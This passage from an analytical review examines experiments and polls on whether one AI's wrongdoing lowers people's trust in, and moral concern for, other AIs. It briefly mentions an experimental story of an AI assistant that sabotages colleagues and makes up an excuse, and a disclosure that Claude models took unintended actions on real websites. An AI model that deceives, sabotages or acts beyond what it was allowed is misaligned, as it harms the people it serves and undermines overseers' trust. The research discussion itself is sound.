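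Ratings of moral agency varied more from one AI to another. Participants held a self-driving Tesla, the highest-rated AI, about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. This variation counts against the strong claim that people see all AIs as the same, because the differences were largest on a moral question. But it is compatible with the weaker claim that people who rate a Tesla and a chatbot differently when both are listed can still lump them together after reading about one bad AI. Manoli and colleagues asked for a single rating of "AIs, in general", so participants couldn't make exceptions.

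A follow-up experiment could therefore have people read a story about an AI misbehaving, then ask their opinions of another copy of that AI, a different company's chatbot, a self-driving car and a robot vacuum cleaner. If people are judging by how similar each one really is to the AI in the story, their opinions should fall most for the copy and hardly at all for the vacuum cleaner. If they see AIs as a single outgroup and don't distinguish between them, their opinions of all four should fall by about the same amount.

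To test whether people group AIs together because they have little experience with them, the researchers could invent a new type of assistant, in an AI and a human version, and show participants a record of its past conduct covering either 10 or 1,000 cases. If experience is all that matters, opinions of the AI and human versions should fall by the same amount when their records are equally long and equally good. Some participants could also read that the offender's mistakes lead to corrections in every other assistant of its type, which should shrink the effect if Dai and colleagues are right about learning. Adding a group of human strangers who have nothing in common with the participants would show whether outsider status matters when the outsiders are human. Each version would need its own neutral story.

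If people had equally good records of AIs and humans, and equal reason to think the members of each group alike, but AIs still lost more, it would be hard to call the difference anything but a double standard.

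## What the finding means for trust in AI and for moral concern about AI

Even if people have good reasons to generalize from one AI to others, doing so could cause harm. Patients might refuse a reliable diagnostic system because of news about an unrelated chatbot. And if some future AIs can suffer, people might care less about their suffering because of something another AI did. Manoli and colleagues raise both worries, but their experiments are directly relevant only to the second, because they measured moral patiency, not trust.

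### Does one AI's failure reduce trust in others?

Manoli and colleagues only infer that trust would fall, but at least one later paper cites this as a finding. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) write in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* that participants "generalized distrust" to all AI systems after observing one AI in "simulated multi-agent tasks". In fact, Manoli's participants only read a story about a single assistant.

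Biswas and colleagues also cite *One Bad Apple*, a short paper by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), as showing that one algorithm's poor performance makes people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. That finding would be very close to the evidence we need, but the paper's abstract gives no results, so it can't support the claim by itself. The abstract only outlines a survey-based experiment with several algorithm-assisted tasks and proposes an explanation based on how much people think humans and AI can achieve together.

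The closest published evidence comes from three more experiments by Longoni and colleagues. Participants read that an algorithm or a person had got most of an agency's decisions wrong. They then imagined needing help from a similar service in their own state, which also used an algorithm or a person, and rated how likely they were to apply. The table gives their average reluctance, from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely to apply).

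| Service | Participants | Algorithm | Person | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 299 | 3.15 | 2.63 | 0.27 |
| Cash aid for families | 201 | 3.97 | 2.93 | 0.55 |
| Consumer protection | 200 | 4.36 | 3.56 | 0.52 |

The effect size is the difference measured in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The disability experiment used a nationally representative sample, and the cash aid experiment recruited people who had young children or were expecting a child. People may badly need these services, so even a modest reluctance could do harm. But participants only reported what they would do, and someone who can't pay the rent may well apply no matter who calculates the benefits.

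It's unclear how much of this reluctance is spillover. These experiments also lacked a neutral story, so participants may have preferred to deal with a person from the start. Longoni and colleagues estimated that only 24% to 30% of the difference came from participants' expectation that the second algorithm would fail too. The rest could be a dislike of algorithmic decisions that has nothing to do with the first algorithm's failure.

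Another experiment, with 200 people, did measure trust. Participants read that an algorithm or a person had failed at monitoring child abuse for the police in Allegheny County, then rated how much they would trust the police in Rhode Island to use one. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person. The difference is very large, but many people would probably distrust a police algorithm for detecting child abuse even if they had never heard of one failing. Expected failure again accounted for only about a quarter of the difference.

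A better test would be easy to run by repeating Manoli and colleagues' second study, which already has the neutral stories that these experiments lack, and adding a question about whether participants would rely on a different AI.

### When the same AI changes task

Biswas and colleagues did observe how people rely on an AI, though they studied spillover between tasks within a single system. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks of ten rounds each. The assistant was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a trip and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer.

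Participants who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because they assume that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That assumption seems too strict, since an assistant that is good at one thing is often good at another, and participants had no other information about it.

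Two of their other results bear on the double standard. People who expected the AI to be accurate were much more likely to let it answer. This supports Manoli and colleagues' assumption that expectations affect reliance, although it concerns accuracy and not honesty. Participants also changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. They were slow to learn from an AI's actual record, whereas one story about sabotage shifted opinions of AIs in general by more than a point, perhaps because a crime is more striking than a grammatical mistake.

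Carryover can also produce too much trust. Someone who has just watched the assistant get nine out of ten picture questions right will expect it to be better at grammar than it is. Reducing spillover would therefore rightly lower trust in some cases.

### Have real incidents damaged trust in other AIs?

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. If people treat AIs as interchangeable, trust in rival chatbots should have fallen too. A poll could test this only if it had asked about each company's AI separately, before and after the disclosure, and no such poll is known.

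The closest available data come from a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of Americans aged 18 to 34, published in August. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), more than three in four did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI. Roughly 70% distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. A repeat of this survey would help, but none has been found either. People can also distrust a chief executive while relying on the company's chatbot every day.

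Other polls ask about the whole industry. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four Americans said that technology firms do too little to prevent harm. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain say they aren't fans of the AI giants. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* adds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. In November, after Anthropic's disclosure, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked Americans about the leaders of all the major AI companies together. These polls can't show spillover because they don't separate the company at fault from the others.

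Trent (2026), in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, argues that mistrust of one major provider spreads to the whole technology, and cites low and falling trust in AI overall. But overall trust would also fall if each company had damaged its own reputation, or if people had turned against AI for other reasons. The News International mentions anger about data centres and fears about jobs, neither of which depends on any AI misbehaving.

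How much an incident damages trust in other AIs may depend largely on whether people see it as the AI's doing or the company's. Longoni and colleagues told 299 people that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits, and asked how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The averages were 5.14 out of 7 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Participants mostly thought that people had made the brand's decisions. If this carries over to AI companies, a headline about a rogue chatbot would hurt rival companies more than a headline about Anthropic's weak safeguards, even if both described the same event.

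### What can designers do about it?

Manoli and colleagues advise designers to make AIs more competent and friendlier, have them apologize for mistakes, be open about their imperfections, and make it clear that different AIs are separate, though the researchers didn't test any of this advice.

The last suggestion has the best support. In Longoni and colleagues' experiments, telling people that benefits algorithms have little in common removed the extra expectation of failure, and so did putting a human in charge of the final decision. But the message has to be true. It was reasonable to say this about algorithms from different contractors, but it would be much less reasonable to say it about leading chatbots, which tend to make the same mistakes. A company that told its customers that these chatbots have little in common would be misinforming them to protect its reputation.

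Making AIs more competent is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped in the experiments, where the assistant was dishonest, not incompetent. It also requires companies to cooperate. If one company's failures damage every company's reputation, each has less reason to pay to prevent its own, and being careful doesn't protect a company from the others' failures. Longoni and colleagues give the example of Best Buy, an American retailer that used an outside firm's algorithm to limit how much customers could return. The algorithm wrongly blocked many customers, and the resulting lawsuit also named other companies that had automated their refund policies. This may not be spillover, though, since those companies may have been sued over their own conduct.

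Apologies and friendliness are more speculative ways to limit the damage. Manoli and colleagues cite research on apologies and trust in AI teammates, but repairing trust in the AI that made a mistake is different from protecting the reputation of other AIs. They suggest that warmth might offset harsh judgements. It might also make a betrayal feel worse, as it does with people.

Openness about AIs' imperfections could reduce the double standard if surprise partly explains it. People who already expect some bad behaviour from AIs would have less reason to change their minds after seeing it. But the double standard would then shrink because people thought worse of AIs from the start, which designers may not want.

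Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users how well a system has done on the task at hand, for instance that eight of its ten factual answers were correct. They didn't test this either. It has a clear advantage over reassurance because it gives people the kind of track record they have for humans but lack for AIs.

### Concern for AIs that did nothing wrong

People who read about the AI saboteur showed less concern for AIs in general. This spillover of moral patiency is a separate problem, because one AI's sabotage may be evidence of how similar AIs will act, but it isn't evidence about whether they can be harmed.

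The statements participants rated concern how we should treat AIs, not what AIs can experience, so participants needn't have concluded that AIs feel less. Some may have thought that AIs' interests count for less after one AI behaved badly. Others may just have liked AIs less and answered accordingly.

One reply is that moral concern can properly depend on more than the capacity to be harmed. For example, we punish thieves and stop doing favours for friends who betray us. Some philosophers go further and hold that moral status itself comes from relationships, so what we owe a robot depends on its place in our lives. On either view, we could owe less to an AI that sabotages its colleagues.

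People also seem to lose concern for other people who do wrong, so the reaction is not specific to AI. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, wrongdoers who had, for instance, physically hurt coworkers or discriminated against them received less compassion. In Manoli and colleagues' second study, participants' concern fell even more for the human saboteur than for the AI.

But this reply is much harder to apply to an AI that did nothing. Someone can deserve punishment only for what they did or helped to do, and a friend's betrayal is no reason to drop our other friends. Other AIs generally didn't choose to be grouped with the saboteur, don't act with it and couldn't have stopped it. A defender of the spillover would need to explain how guilt passes from one AI to another. The fact that both are AIs doesn't explain it, just as being human doesn't make one person guilty of what another did.

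The hardest case is two chatbots that run on the same model, because the second may not be a different AI and probably shares whatever tendencies led the first to misbehave. A dangerous tendency justifies precautions, but not a lack of moral concern. Doctors may isolate an infectious patient who has harmed nobody, but they still owe that patient pain relief.

A loss of moral concern matters for AIs only if they can be harmed. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, report that experts agree no current AI is sentient, though most think AI sentience is possible. Harm to AIs is therefore mostly a worry about the future. Harm to humans might come sooner, since Manoli and colleagues suggest that spillover could lead people to mistreat AIs and to behave worse in general.

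### What makes people more concerned about AIs

Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 participants to test how descriptions of one AI affect attitudes toward AIs in general. The AI was a "smart artificial assistant" called Corion, which did much the same work as Ezal. In some versions Corion was autonomous: it could switch itself on, and it stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. In others it was sentient and took intense pleasure in a cool breeze. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

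Both descriptions generally raised moral consideration for AIs as a group, so one AI can improve the group's standing as well as damage it. According to the paper, sentience raised moral consideration more than autonomy did, while autonomy raised perceived threat more.

The evidence that sentience affects moral consideration more than autonomy does is mixed. When separate experiments tested the two descriptions, autonomy had the larger effect on how people thought we should treat AIs (0.44 standard deviations against 0.24), and the effect of sentience narrowly missed significance. Sentience had the larger effect in the two later experiments, which combined the descriptions, but in the larger of those experiments the two effects on this measure were close. The paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments also finds a larger effect for sentience, but it averages over every outcome, including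 how much of a mind people saw in Corion.

The result for threat is more consistent. Describing AIs as autonomous made them seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy, though only slightly in the largest. Describing them as sentient did so in one experiment out of three. Neither description reliably affected support for banning advanced AI.

These results help interpret the double standard. In the first experiment, reading about an autonomous assistant raised the treatment ratings of AIs in general by about 0.6 points, on a scale very similar to the one Manoli and colleagues used, and reading about a saboteur lowered them by almost exactly as much. An AI that invents an excuse for missing a deadline surely also seems autonomous, so the wrongdoing itself, rather than autonomy alone, probably explains the fall.

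The two kinds of spillover also differ in how well people can justify them. If one AI could really feel pleasure, that would be a reason to take the possibility more seriously in similar AIs, but one AI's sabotage gives no comparable reason to take that possibility less seriously.

### Moral concern in the wider public

Outside the laboratory, Americans' moral concern for AIs rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, according to 3,500 responses to the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). The press reported many AI failures in this period. Longoni and colleagues cite a count of more than 370 incidents in the three years to 2022. So bad news about particular AIs doesn't seem to have stopped concern from growing, although it might have grown faster without such news.

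In the latest survey wave with published results, from November and December 2024, 66% of a nationally representative sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. People may support a ban because they fear sentient AIs or because they don't want to create beings that suffer, so this support is not necessarily a sign of hostility. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave in 2025, without giving its results, and new research in Japan on spillover from interactions with robots.

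The 2024 wave also reveals a weakness in the double-standard experiments by Manoli and colleagues, who recruited their participants through the website Prolific. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared answers to the same survey from 1,099 people in the representative sample and 1,510 Prolific users. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Prolific users showed less moral concern for AIs, and only 57% of them supported the ban.

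The two samples differed by only about 0.2 points on the index closest to Manoli and colleagues' patiency scale, and lower initial ratings needn't change how much people's ratings shift after reading a story. The difference between the samples therefore doesn't show that the double standard is an artefact of Prolific.

Experience with AI may matter more. In the 2024 survey, 64% of Prolific users had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample. Nearly half of the representative sample had no experience with AIs. If people generalize from one AI because they have encountered so few, the wider public should do so more than the participants did, and the experiments would have underestimated the double standard. In that case, the double standard should shrink as more people use AI.
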